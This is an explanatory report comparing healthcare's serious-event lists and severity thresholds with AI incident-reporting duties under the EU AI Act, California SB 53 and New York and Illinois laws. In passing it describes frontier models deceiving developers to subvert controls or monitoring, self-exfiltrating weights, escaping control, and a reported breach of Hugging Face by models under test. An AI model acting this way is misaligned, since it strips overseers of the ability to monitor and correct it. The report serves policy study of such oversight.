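# What healthcare's harm reporting lists teach about defining a reportable AI incident

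## Two ways to define an event that must be reported

A mandatory incident report is a notice that the law requires an organisation to send to a public authority after a certain kind of event. Airlines file them after accidents, medical device makers after deaths and malfunctions, and hospitals in many US states after serious injuries to patients. Companies that build artificial intelligence now face similar duties. The European Union's AI Act requires reports from providers of AI systems it classes as high-risk, and California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models.

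Each of these duties needs a trigger, the set of facts that obliges someone to report. Drafters have two basic ways to write one. An event list names particular events that must be reported whenever they occur as described. A severity threshold makes any kind of event reportable once its harm reaches a stated level. American healthcare has used both for more than twenty years, long enough for auditors and researchers to see some of the problems.

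### What a report is for

*To Err Is Human* (2000), first released in 1999, did much to shape the rules American hospitals now work under. It came from a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health. The committee estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year in US hospitals. Even the lower figure was more than the number who died each year from highway accidents, breast cancer or AIDS, as the committee's chair, William Richardson, pointed out in the news report *IOM calls for new agency, mandatory reporting*. At least a third of states already ran some kind of reporting programme, but many of their officials told the committee they had the resources for only limited analysis, and few states combined their reports to look for patterns.

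The committee saw two uses for a report, holding a provider to account and supplying information that makes care safer, and warned that the two "can prove difficult to satisfy simultaneously". The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which explains the reporting duty in the EU law, adds a third use, early warning, so that authorities can spot a harmful pattern in time to act on it. A drafter therefore has to consider accountability, learning and early warning, which favor different definitions.

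A narrow trigger is better suited to accountability, because an authority that may fine a hospital or publish its name has to show that the event happened and that the hospital had a duty to report it. Deaths and serious injuries suit this purpose because, in the committee's view, they are easy to identify and hard to hide.

A warning has to arrive quickly, often before anyone has established the cause, so a trigger that requires proof of harm or fault is of little use for warnings. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential American scheme for pilots and other aviation staff, sometimes alerts the industry after a single report if the hazard is serious enough.

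Learning from incidents requires many candid reports. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm, 18% did minor or temporary harm, and under 1% did major harm. A definition limited to major harm would have excluded nearly all of those reports. People also describe their own mistakes frankly only when they trust that nobody will punish them. The aviation scheme began under the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates pilots, and moved to NASA because pilots were reluctant to report to their regulator.

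One definition could in principle serve all three purposes, but in practice a wide trigger with penalties attached deters the people whose accounts would be most useful and floods the authority with trivial reports. The Commission defends the AI Act's restriction to serious incidents as a way to filter out reports that call for no action. Wei and Heim reviewed nine safety-critical industries and found that systems built for both learning and accountability are rare, because the two goals tend to require opposite design choices.

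The Institute of Medicine committee proposed two kinds of reporting system, which would operate separately. A nationwide mandatory system would cover adverse events (injuries caused by medical treatment) that ended in death or serious harm, and the results of the analysis would be public. Voluntary, confidential systems would cover lesser injuries and events without injury, and the law would shield their reports from use in lawsuits. The committee wanted to keep the mandatory system narrow because reports cost money to file and more to analyse, and a report that nobody analyses can persuade staff that reporting is a waste of time.

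Congress did not create the national system, and states kept building their own. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, has since blamed the lack of a common framework for healthcare's fragmented and inconsistent incident data. It proposes the same combination of mandatory and voluntary reporting for AI, under one set of minimum requirements, plus a way for members of the public to report incidents.

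### A sponge and a wrong dose

Splitting the job settles which purpose the mandatory report serves first, but not how to describe the events that must be reported. In its recommendation, the committee described them in two ways, as events that result in death or serious harm and as "a defined list of adverse events".

The National Quality Forum, a non-profit, keeps a list of serious reportable events that more than 30 states have adopted in whole or part. The current edition, in the Joint Commission and National Quality Forum's *Aligning Patient Safety Event Reporting* (2026), includes a surgical sponge left inside a patient "regardless of the type of procedure or the outcome". The event is complete once the team has finished closing the skin, even if the patient is still under anaesthetic in the operating room. Nobody has to assess whether the sponge caused an injury before deciding to report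 it.

Now suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the prescribed dose of a blood thinner. Under a severity threshold nobody can yet say whether the event counts. The Joint Commission's *Sentinel Event Policy* (2026) is the best-known American example of such a threshold. The commission accredits healthcare organisations, and it defines a sentinel event as one that reaches a patient and results in death, severe harm or permanent harm, leaving aside harm that comes mainly from the patient's illness. If the patient bleeds into the brain, the overdose is a sentinel event. If the patient never bleeds, it is not, although the nurse made exactly the same mistake. (Reporting to the commission is voluntary. What the threshold fixes is which events a hospital must analyse and correct.)

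A hospital can apply the sponge rule the same day because the rule depends only on what happened. The overdose rule depends on the outcome, so the hospital has to wait, and then someone has to judge how bad the injury was and whether the drug or the disease caused it. But the overdose rule also covers mistakes that no drafter has thought of, which a list of specific events can't do.

Real schemes mix the two. The National Quality Forum's list includes medication errors, but only when the patient suffers serious harm, so that entry works like a threshold. The Joint Commission applies a general test but also names retained objects separately. A drafter who chooses a list therefore still has to decide whether each entry should carry a harm condition.

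AI law already has an example of each. The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" is mainly a severity threshold. An incident or malfunction becomes reportable once it leads, directly or indirectly, to death, serious harm to health or one of a few other stated harms. If an AI system that helps run a gas network misreads the pressure and people die in an explosion, the provider must report it, but the definition does not apply if an engineer notices the false reading and shuts a valve in time. California's SB 53 instead uses a short list of "critical safety incidents", one of which requires no injury. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) explains that this item covers a frontier model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour. The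 behaviour must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. This item is the closest equivalent in AI law to the sponge, although deception is much harder to recognise.

### Events outside the definition and reports that never arrive

Any trigger excludes some events, and two kinds of excluded event matter most for safety. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as the overdose that produced no bleeding, or one that a pharmacist caught before the drug reached the ward. A precursor is a failure or behaviour that makes later serious harm more likely, whether or not anyone has been hurt. For example, the National Quality Forum does not count a mark drawn on the wrong body part before an operation as wrong-site surgery, but says it may point to a precursor. In an AI company, the equivalent might be a monitoring tool that stopped recording for a week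 without anyone noticing.

Other hazardous industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system that does this for AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a comparative assessment, has separate criteria for whether a reporting duty exists and whether reporting explicitly covers near misses, hazardous situations or precursors of major risks, so a country can meet one without meeting the other.

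Events that fall within a definition may still go unreported. Sometimes the cause is downward classification, which means placing an event in a less serious category than the facts support, so that a duty or penalty does not apply. A hospital might describe a severe injury as moderate, or attribute it to the patient's illness. The motive need not be dishonest, because borderline cases are common and the person deciding has reason to prefer the milder reading. Wei and Heim describe a plainer case in the car industry, where manufacturers exploited unclear federal rules on which defect documents they had to hand over. The manufacturers denied that certain problems concerned safety, and one later issued a voluntary recall for the same problems the regulator had identified.

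The capture rate is the share of harmful events that an organisation reports. To estimate it, investigators find harmful events by an independent method, such as reading a sample of patient records, and count how many of them the organisation had also reported. A count of reports alone doesn't show how many events went unreported. Colorado's programme received 17 reports in its first two years and more than 1,000 ten years later, an increase too large to be plausibly explained by its hospitals becoming more dangerous.

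When measured, the share of harm events that hospitals capture can be low. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (July 2025), from the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), checked whether hospitals' own systems had picked up harm events that an earlier review had found among Medicare patients. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, the hospitals had missed 49% of the 266 events, and it was unclear whether they had captured another 16%, so the capture rate was between 35% and 51%. In 46% of the missed cases, staff had not considered the event to be harm. These were internal systems, where a report has the fewest consequences for the hospital. HHS OIG attributed much of the shortfall to narrow definitions of harm, so at least part of the problem is how the definitions are written.

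### How far hospitals resemble AI developers

Healthcare is comparable to AI because in both fields the organisation that must report an event usually knows the most about it and has reasons not to report it. A hospital holds the patient's chart and the sponge count, but reporting takes staff time and may lead to fines, lawsuits and bad press. An AI developer holds the logs and the test results, but a report could reveal its failures to competitors. Wei and Heim observe that developers have been reluctant to share technical details of their models, and that competition may discourage voluntary reports. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) favours a reporting system for AI modelled on those in healthcare and transport, but holds that it must align the incentives of those involved to succeed. Some of the experts cited by the Institute of Medicine held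 that all reporting is in effect voluntary, since an organisation can avoid even a mandated report. In both fields, then, the first to apply the definition will be an organisation that knows the facts and has a reason to decide that the event doesn't qualify.

If anything, the problem is worse in AI for events inside the company. A death on a ward leaves a chart and a grieving family, and outsiders may ask questions even when the hospital stays silent. If a model evades its monitoring, the only evidence may be log files on the developer's servers. The hospital comparison is less useful for harm to users. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the developer may not see some harms, especially diffuse ones, until the people affected complain.

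The comparison with healthcare is also weaker because there are far fewer AI developers to oversee. The Joint Commission evaluates more than 23,000 healthcare organisations and programmes, while only a handful of companies build frontier models. An authority that oversees thousands of hospitals can remove the names from reports and still publish patterns, or notice that one hospital reports far less than others of its size. When there are only a few developers, the description of an event may be enough to identify the company, and a year without reports is hard to interpret, but a regulator can get to know every developer individually. This difference in numbers applies mainly to the American state laws, because the AI Act's high-risk category includes recruitment and credit-scoring software, among much else, and so covers many more firms.

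Hospitals also have a better idea of what to look for. For example, surgical teams count sponges because they know that sponges get lost. The National Quality Forum lists an event only if it is serious and largely preventable under accepted standards of care, and its experts reviewed more than 70 candidates for the latest revision. AI has few such settled standards. Gailmard and colleagues argue that many of its risks may become apparent only after release, and Wei and Heim expect types of incident that nobody has anticipated. A closed list written now will therefore probably have more gaps than a hospital list. A severity threshold would cover incidents missing from the list, but only after someone has been hurt.

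That delay could do far more harm in AI than in medicine. A medication error usually injures one patient, and the next hospital can learn from it. A fault in a widely used model can recur in many places before anyone connects the cases. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether such repeats make one incident or many, a question hospitals seldom face because an event such as a sponge left in the body involves a single patient. California's law concerns single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion in damage. If the first reportable event is a disaster on that scale, the report comes too late to serve as a warning, though it may still serve accountability. Near misses and precursors therefore probably deserve more weight in an AI definition than hospital rules have given them. Healthcare can supply evidence of how organisations behave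 once a definition binds them, and that evidence should apply to AI better than the particular harms that hospitals chose to count.

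## What the EU and US state AI laws require to be reported

The EU AI Act contains two duties to report serious incidents. One applies to high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps to run a power grid. The other applies to the most capable general-purpose models, which companies build into chatbots, coding tools and other products. The California, New York and Illinois laws cover only the developers of such models. These laws differ mainly in how they treat events in which nobody has yet been hurt.

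### The EU definition for high-risk systems

For high-risk systems, the provider must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, in the country where the incident happened. The provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. Two annexes to the Act define which systems are high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including exam marking, recruitment, credit scoring, emergency dispatch and border control. Annex I lists EU product laws for goods such as toys, lifts and medical devices, and an AI system can be high-risk if it is a safety component of one of those products.

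Article 3(49) sets two conditions. There must be an incident or malfunction of an AI system, and it must lead, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four harms:

- (a) someone dies or suffers serious harm to their health;
- (b) critical infrastructure suffers a disruption that is both serious and irreversible;
- (c) someone breaches an obligation in EU law "intended to protect fundamental rights";
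- (d) property or the environment suffers serious harm.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, a law meant to simplify it. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amendments did not change this definition.

The Act does not define "incident". The European Commission's draft guidance describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, and a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended or as well as the provider's technical documentation specifies. Its examples include misclassifications, temporary downtime and significant drops in accuracy. Faults like these are routine in many AI systems, so the first condition excludes very little, and whether an event is reportable depends almost entirely on the harm.

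The Commission proposes a test for causation familiar from negligence law. The fault caused the harm if the harm would not have happened without it, or probably would not have. This holds even if a human decision came in between. For example, if software misreads a scan and a doctor relies on the result and gives the wrong treatment, the software has indirectly caused the injury. The test covers the system's intended use and any misuse the provider could reasonably have foreseen, but not harm that users cause through their own unexpected errors.

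The EU threshold for harm to health is lower than the Joint Commission's threshold for a sentinel event. The European Commission's list of serious harms, which is based on EU guidance for medical devices, includes temporary impairment of a bodily function, a longer hospital stay and serious psychological illness. An AI dispatch system that ranks a stroke call too low would meet the definition if the resulting delay lengthened the patient's hospital stay.

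The EU list also includes medical treatment to prevent a life-threatening illness or an impairment, so it covers some events that a hospital might call near misses. In the earlier example of the blood thinner overdose, if doctors give an antidote in time and the patient never bleeds, the overdose is not a sentinel event, but the emergency treatment would itself count as serious harm under the EU list.

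The bar is much higher for disruption of infrastructure, which must be irreversible as well as serious. The draft guidance's examples of irreversible damage include the destruction of specialised equipment that is hard to replace, contaminated water or soil, and the loss of civil registries or patient records that cannot be reconstructed. If an AI system wrongly cuts power to a region for two days, and engineers restore it with no deaths or ruined equipment, the disruption is serious, but the provider does not have to report it under point (b). The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, is broader. It requires operators of essential services to report an incident that has caused or "is capable of causing" severe disruption, so the grid operator might have to report the same blackout.

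Point (c) is the only one of the four without the word "serious". Read literally, it would make a single unlawful rejection by a recruitment tool reportable. The European Commission rejects that reading, arguing that Article 73 covers only serious incidents. Its draft guidance proposes that providers report only breaches that interfere significantly with fundamental rights "on a large scale". Its examples are systems that fail whole groups of people, such as credit-scoring software that excludes people who live in certain neighbourhoods. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation whose framework the EU tries to follow, defines a serious AI incident similarly but requires "a serious violation of human rights". The guidance would bring the EU rule close to the OECD's without changing the Act.

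Under point (d), damage to property is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose. Under the Commission's draft, the repair cost should exceed 5% of the purchase price, but it is not decisive. A provider should also consider whether the property has cultural or historical importance and whether people depend on it for their livelihood. For environmental damage, the factors include how far it extends, how long it lasts and whether it is reversible.

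Each of these points requires something bad to have happened already. The OECD uses the term "AI hazard" for an event that could have caused harm, but Article 73 creates no duty to report hazards. A near-disaster may still fall under Article 20(2), which requires a provider to inform the authorities once it learns that its high-risk system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

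### Deadlines, and products that report under other laws

Article 73 requires the provider to report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or that a causal link is reasonably likely. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* allows at most 15 days in the ordinary case, 10 days after a death and two days after a disruption of critical infrastructure, counted from when the provider (or in some cases the organisation using the system) becomes aware of the incident. A provider that lacks some of the facts may send an incomplete report and complete it later. The European Commission recommends doing so when it is still unclear whether damage to infrastructure is irreversible.

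The two-day limit also applies to a "widespread infringement", which is a breach of EU law that harms, or is likely to harm, the collective interests of people in several member states. In the Commission's view, a provider has to report a widespread infringement under Article 73 only if it is also a serious incident. On this reading, the category shortens the deadline for some serious incidents but does not make any more events reportable, even though its definition includes breaches that are only likely to cause harm.

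Several groups of providers have a narrower duty or none. Under Article 73(10) of the AI Act, the provider of an AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, reports only breaches of fundamental rights obligations. It reports deaths and injuries to the authorities that supervise medical devices. The provider would therefore usually report the misread scan in the draft guidance under device law, even though the Commission uses it to explain the AI Act.

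That may be better for learning, because the EU's Medical Device Regulation counts events that might have led to death or a serious decline in someone's health as serious incidents, along with those that did. A dangerous fault in diagnostic software can therefore count as a serious incident before it injures a patient, while an equally dangerous fault in an emergency dispatch system does not.

Article 73(9) makes a similar exception for Annex III systems whose providers already have equivalent reporting duties under another EU law. Under the AI Act, these providers too must report only breaches of fundamental rights obligations. The exception avoids duplicate reports, but the other law's definition then determines whether a provider must report a safety problem.

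The Act's reporting duty does not cover AI safety components in cars, aircraft, trains or ships. Article 2(2) leaves most of the rules for these products to their own legislation, and the Omnibus added machinery to the group. Recital 42 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, obliges the Commission to add requirements that reflect Article 73 to the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. A factory robot's AI should therefore be subject to a comparable reporting duty under the machinery rules.

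The Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. If a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model, it will usually report to the Commission's AI Office, which must then pass the relevant information to a national authority. The same applies to high-risk systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. The definition and the deadlines stay the same.

### Draft guidance and a disputed start date

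The Act gave the Commission until 2 August 2025 to issue guidance on Article 73. The Commission published a draft on 26 September 2025. The final version was still unpublished after the Omnibus appeared in the EU's official journal in July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, and the Commission does not seem to have published it since. The 5% test for property and the "large scale" test for fundamental rights are therefore proposals that the Commission may still change, and even final guidance would not bind the courts.

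Sources also disagree about when the duty begins. The banner on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* lists incident reporting as in force from that day. The Future of Privacy Forum, however, says the Omnibus moves the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

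The amended text largely resolves the conflict. Article 113, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, postpones only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which set out how to classify high-risk systems, what requirements those systems must meet and most of what their providers must do. Article 73 is in a later chapter, so it still applies from the general start date of 2 August 2026. But the postponed sections include Article 6, which determines whether a system is high-risk. Until Article 6 applies, no system is legally high-risk, so no provider has a serious incident to report under Article 73.

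The Commission reasoned in the same way when it presented its proposal to member states, in slides reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025). It explained that duties outside the postponed sections might already apply but would "not yet have practical effect". It used a different article as its example, but the final law postpones the same three sections as the proposal. Article 73 has therefore formally applied since August 2026, but providers will not have to act on it until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I.

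Some systems may stay outside the duty for longer. Recital 39 of the Omnibus describes a grace period for any type and model of system if the provider lawfully supplied at least one unit before the relevant date. The provider may keep supplying identical units without additional obligations as long as the design remains unchanged. A recruitment tool launched in 2026 could therefore remain exempt well after 2027 unless its design changes significantly.

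### General-purpose models with systemic risk

The EU's other reporting duty, Article 55(1)(c), has applied since 2 August 2025. It covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

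These providers must track and document serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Article 55 sets no deadline in days and does not define a serious incident. The definition in Article 3(49) fits poorly because it concerns the failure of an AI system, and a model is only one component of a system. The Commission's draft guidance expressly leaves this duty out.

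Most of the detail comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Companies choose whether to sign the code, and those that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Commitment 9 of the code sets a deadline for the first report according to what happened:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
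- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations.

Each period begins when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. The company must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that.

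The five-day category has no counterpart in Article 3(49). It includes the theft of model weights, which are the numerical values a model learns in training and needs to run. It also includes self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights to a place outside the developer's control. Neither event has to injure anyone to be reportable. Theft is a clear example of a precursor, because whoever holds stolen weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A company that has not signed the code could argue that theft alone is not a serious incident, because Article 3(49) does not mention it.

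Under the code, a signatory that reports a serious incident should include any related patterns from its monitoring, such as data on near misses. A signatory with many near misses but no serious incident has no such report in which to include them.

The Commission issued a reporting template for these models on 4 November 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* describes it as a way to show compliance with Article 55(1)(c), with fields that follow the code's list of required information. This template is final, unlike the one for high-risk systems, which the Commission released in draft with the September guidance.

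Under Article 2(8), the Act also does not apply to research, testing or development on a model that is not yet on the market, which is when a developer may first see a new model behave dangerously. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI models under test was reportable, but that future incidents may not be. In November 2026, the Commission requested more information from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

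### California's four critical safety incidents

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. The law added section 22757.11 to California's Business and Professions Code, which defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone accesses, modifies or copies a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
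2. Harm results because a catastrophic risk has materialised.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first and third parts of the definition resemble the medication errors on the National Quality Forum's list, because each names an event but also requires harm. The law requires only "bodily injury," which can be minor, whereas the EU requires serious harm to health. But the developer has to connect the injury to the theft or the loss of control, which could be hard if thieves ran the model on their own computers.

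The second limb depends on scale. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three forms:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- it carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
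- it evades the control of its developer or user.

Because property damage can be enough, this limb does not strictly require a death or injury, but it does require harm.

Only the fourth limb applies before any harm has occurred, and it is narrow. The model must use deception, and its behaviour must show that a catastrophe has become materially more likely. If a software bug disables a monitoring tool for a week, the developer loses a safeguard but does not have to report the failure, because no model has deceived anyone.

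Under SB 53's harm conditions, a developer does not have to report every theft of model weights. Suppose hackers copy the weights of a developer's most capable model in March and use the model in September to attack a hospital network, killing a patient. SB 53 would require no report until the developer discovers that the theft led to a death, which may be well after September. A signatory to the EU code that supplies the same model in Europe would have to report the theft within five days of learning of it.

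The developer must notify the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must instead alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour deadline applies only to an event that already meets the definition of a critical safety incident, so it would not apply to stolen weights that had not yet caused any harm, however dangerous the thieves' plans were.

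SB 53 reaches further than the AI Act in covering developers' internal use of their models. The duty to report applies whether or not the model has been released, and the report form must record whether the incident involved internal use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries could describe dangerous tendencies that have not produced a critical safety incident, although the developer decides what to assess.

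### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature first approved a much wider definition. The RAISE Act that it passed in June 2025 covered actual "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. It also covered four kinds of event that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of such harm:

- a model acting autonomously, other than at a user's request;
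- the theft, accidental release or escape of model weights;
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls;
- unauthorised use of a model.

None of these events had to injure anyone to be reportable. A developer would have had to report the March theft if it provided evidence of increased risk, and perhaps the monitoring failure too.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it. The 2026 amendment replaced much of the text with language modelled on California's SB 53, including a definition of a critical safety incident that closely follows California's. As a result, the law covers far fewer kinds of event than the original bill would have. The main difference from California's rule is a shorter reporting deadline. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) gives the deadline as 72 hours and the start date as 1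 January 2027. The duty falls on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, whereas California's also applies to smaller frontier developers.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and The Paypers describes it as similar to the New York and California laws. From 2028, it also requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year. No earlier state law required this, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

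### How far the laws mix lists and thresholds

These laws could all be called hybrids of list and threshold, like most real reporting schemes. California's definition fits that description well. It covers two named events that count only if they cause harm, one category that depends on the scale of the harm, and one precursor to harm. New York's amended definition has much the same mixture, and the EU code becomes a hybrid by adding cybersecurity breaches to the harms in Article 3(49).

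The EU definition for high-risk systems is a poor fit with healthcare's list approach. Three of its four points are severity thresholds. As enacted, point (c) works like a list item because it names a type of breach and sets no level of harm, but the Commission's draft guidance would make it a threshold too. If the final guidance keeps that reading, the definition will in effect contain only severity thresholds and no precursors.

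The other laws cover only a few specific precursors, namely deception by a model in the American definitions and security breaches in the EU code. None of the definitions in the table would require a developer to report losing a safeguard through an ordinary technical fault if there was no security breach or harm.

| Law | What must have happened | Type | Latest first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 3(49)(a) | Death or serious harm to health | Severity threshold | 10 days for a death, otherwise 15 |
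| EU AI Act, Article 3(49)(b) | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Severity threshold | 2 days |
| EU AI Act, Article 3(49)(c) | Breach of fundamental rights obligations | List item as enacted, severity threshold in the draft guidance | 15 days, or 2 if widespread |
| EU AI Act, Article 3(49)(d) | Serious harm to property or the environment | Severity threshold | 15 days, or 2 if part of a widespread infringement |
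| EU Code of Practice, harms taken from Article 3(49) | Any of the four harms above, involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | As for Article 3(49) | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| EU Code of Practice, added category | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or self-exfiltration of weights | Precursor | 5 days |
| California SB 53, first limb | Unauthorised access to weights, or their modification or copying, that results in death or bodily injury | List item with a harm condition | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
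| California SB 53, second limb | Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Severity threshold | Same |
| California SB 53, third limb | Loss of control that causes death or bodily injury | List item with a harm condition | Same |
| California SB 53, fourth limb | Deception of the developer that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Precursor | Same |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Events closely modelled on California's four limbs | Same mixture as California | 72 hours |

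## Choosing between an event list and a severity threshold

The AI laws combine two designs that American healthcare developed separately. The Joint Commission adopted its severity threshold in 1996, and the National Quality Forum published its first event list in 2002. Federal inspectors have since checked a national sample of patient records against the forum's list. Their results can be used to estimate how much harm each design covers and how much of that harm hospitals report.

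### How the National Quality Forum builds its list

The National Quality Forum's *Serious Reportable Events in Healthcare* (2011) named 29 events. Each had to be serious, "largely, if not entirely, preventable" and unambiguous, meaning that people could readily agree on whether it had happened. The current edition, published in January 2026, names 28 events and drops "unambiguous" from the criteria. The forum now tries to reduce ambiguity through detailed guidance on each event, which defines the terms and gives examples of what to exclude.

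The Joint Commission and National Quality Forum define the two remaining criteria. An event is serious if it causes death, causes harm that needs a major intervention such as surgery, or leaves the patient less able to do daily tasks such as eating and dressing. It is largely preventable if staff could probably have avoided it by following accepted standards of care. A hospital does not have to be certain that an event was largely preventable before reporting it, according to the National Quality Forum's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The latest review dropped physical assault and care by people impersonating doctors or nurses, partly because experts doubted that these events were largely preventable.

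The list has four categories of events. Seven are procedural events, which concern surgery, anaesthesia, radiotherapy and similar treatment. Four are product or device events, including contaminated drugs and faulty gas supplies. Five are patient protection events, including suicide attempts and sending a baby home with the wrong family. The other 12 are care provision events, the forum's term for events that arise in routine care, including burns, falls and medication errors.

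Nine of the 28 events are reportable whatever the outcome. One is surgery "performed at the wrong site, on the wrong patient", or using the wrong procedure. A hospital applies this entry by comparing what the surgeon did with what the patient agreed to. If the consent form names the left knee and the surgeon cuts into the right, the event is reportable even if the surgeon notices at once and the patient heals completely.

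The remaining 19 events require serious harm, as in "Patient harm associated with a fall". A patient who slips in the bathroom and bruises a hip has not had a serious reportable event. If the hip breaks and needs surgery, the fall may count, but someone still has to judge whether the hospital could have prevented it, for example by assessing the patient's risk of falling.

The forum waives the harm condition for nine events that reveal a weakness in a hospital's safety systems and could seriously hurt someone. One is bringing an unscreened object into an MRI scanner room, where the magnet can pull metal through the air. Most of the nine are specific acts like this. The broad entries, including all 12 care provision events, have a harm condition. If every harmless medication error counted, hospitals would have to file far more reports than a state could analyse.

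### How the Joint Commission's threshold works

The Joint Commission counts an event that kills a patient or causes severe or permanent harm, unless the harm comes mainly from the patient's illness. The harm need not be both severe and permanent. The Joint Commission's *Comprehensive Accreditation Manual for Hospitals* (2024) contains the same definition.

The second sentence of that definition makes the threshold lower than it may appear. Permanent harm includes any lasting change to a patient's health, so a patch of numb skin from a badly placed needle could qualify. Severe harm means a life-threatening injury that impairs the patient's functioning or quality of life and needs treatment or continuous monitoring. It counts even if the patient recovers fully within a week.

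Unlike the forum's criteria, the threshold does not require the event to be preventable. According to the commission's 2024 manual, an adverse event need not result from an error. An unpredictable, life-threatening allergic reaction to a drug could therefore be a sentinel event but would not belong on the forum's list.

The commission also names about 20 kinds of sentinel event, and describes these examples as "not comprehensive". Some, including wrong-site surgery, count whatever the outcome. That probably explains why 28% of the 1,575 events organisations reported to the commission in 2024 involved moderate, mild or no harm, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *11 most common sentinel events in 2024*. When an organisation is unsure whether an event qualifies, the policy still requires a full analysis. From January 2027, the commission will replace its named events with the forum's 28,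 except for three on violence against staff, which it will keep.

### How much harm each design covers

The most useful evidence comes from the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* (2010). Its inspectors drew a random sample of 780 patients from the nearly one million people on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older Americans, who left hospital in October 2008. To screen the sample, coders looked for billing codes that indicated a condition had developed in hospital, nurses read the records for signs of harm, and the inspectors flagged anyone readmitted within 30 days. Physicians then read the full records of the 420 cases that remained and judged whether medical care had harmed the patient, how bad the harm was, whether it was preventable and whether the event was on the forum's list.

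The physicians found 302 harm events. They classified 128 as adverse events, nearly all of which at least prolonged a hospital stay. The other 174 required treatment but caused no lasting harm.

Only five of the 302 events were on the forum's list. Two were deaths from medication errors and three were deep pressure ulcers, or bedsores. The list covered two of the 18 events that killed or seriously disabled a patient. Its coverage was poor even for a familiar danger such as medication. Seven of the 12 deaths involved drugs, but the physicians matched only two of those seven to the list. In five of the seven, the patient bled after taking a blood thinner. In some of the seven, the problem was that staff had not adequately treated a known side effect.

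Some of this shortfall is deliberate, because the forum lists only events that are largely preventable. The physicians considered about 130 of the 302 harm events (44%) preventable. Five events would be only about 4% of those, so the preventability criterion explains a small part of the gap.

The inspectors did not apply the Joint Commission's threshold, but their data allow a rough estimate of how many events would have met it. They graded each event on a standard harm scale. A comparison published with the forum's current list matches the commission's three levels of harm to three grades on that scale: permanent harm, intervention to keep the patient alive, and death. About 45 events received one of those grades, or 38% of the events that prolonged a hospital stay or caused more serious harm.

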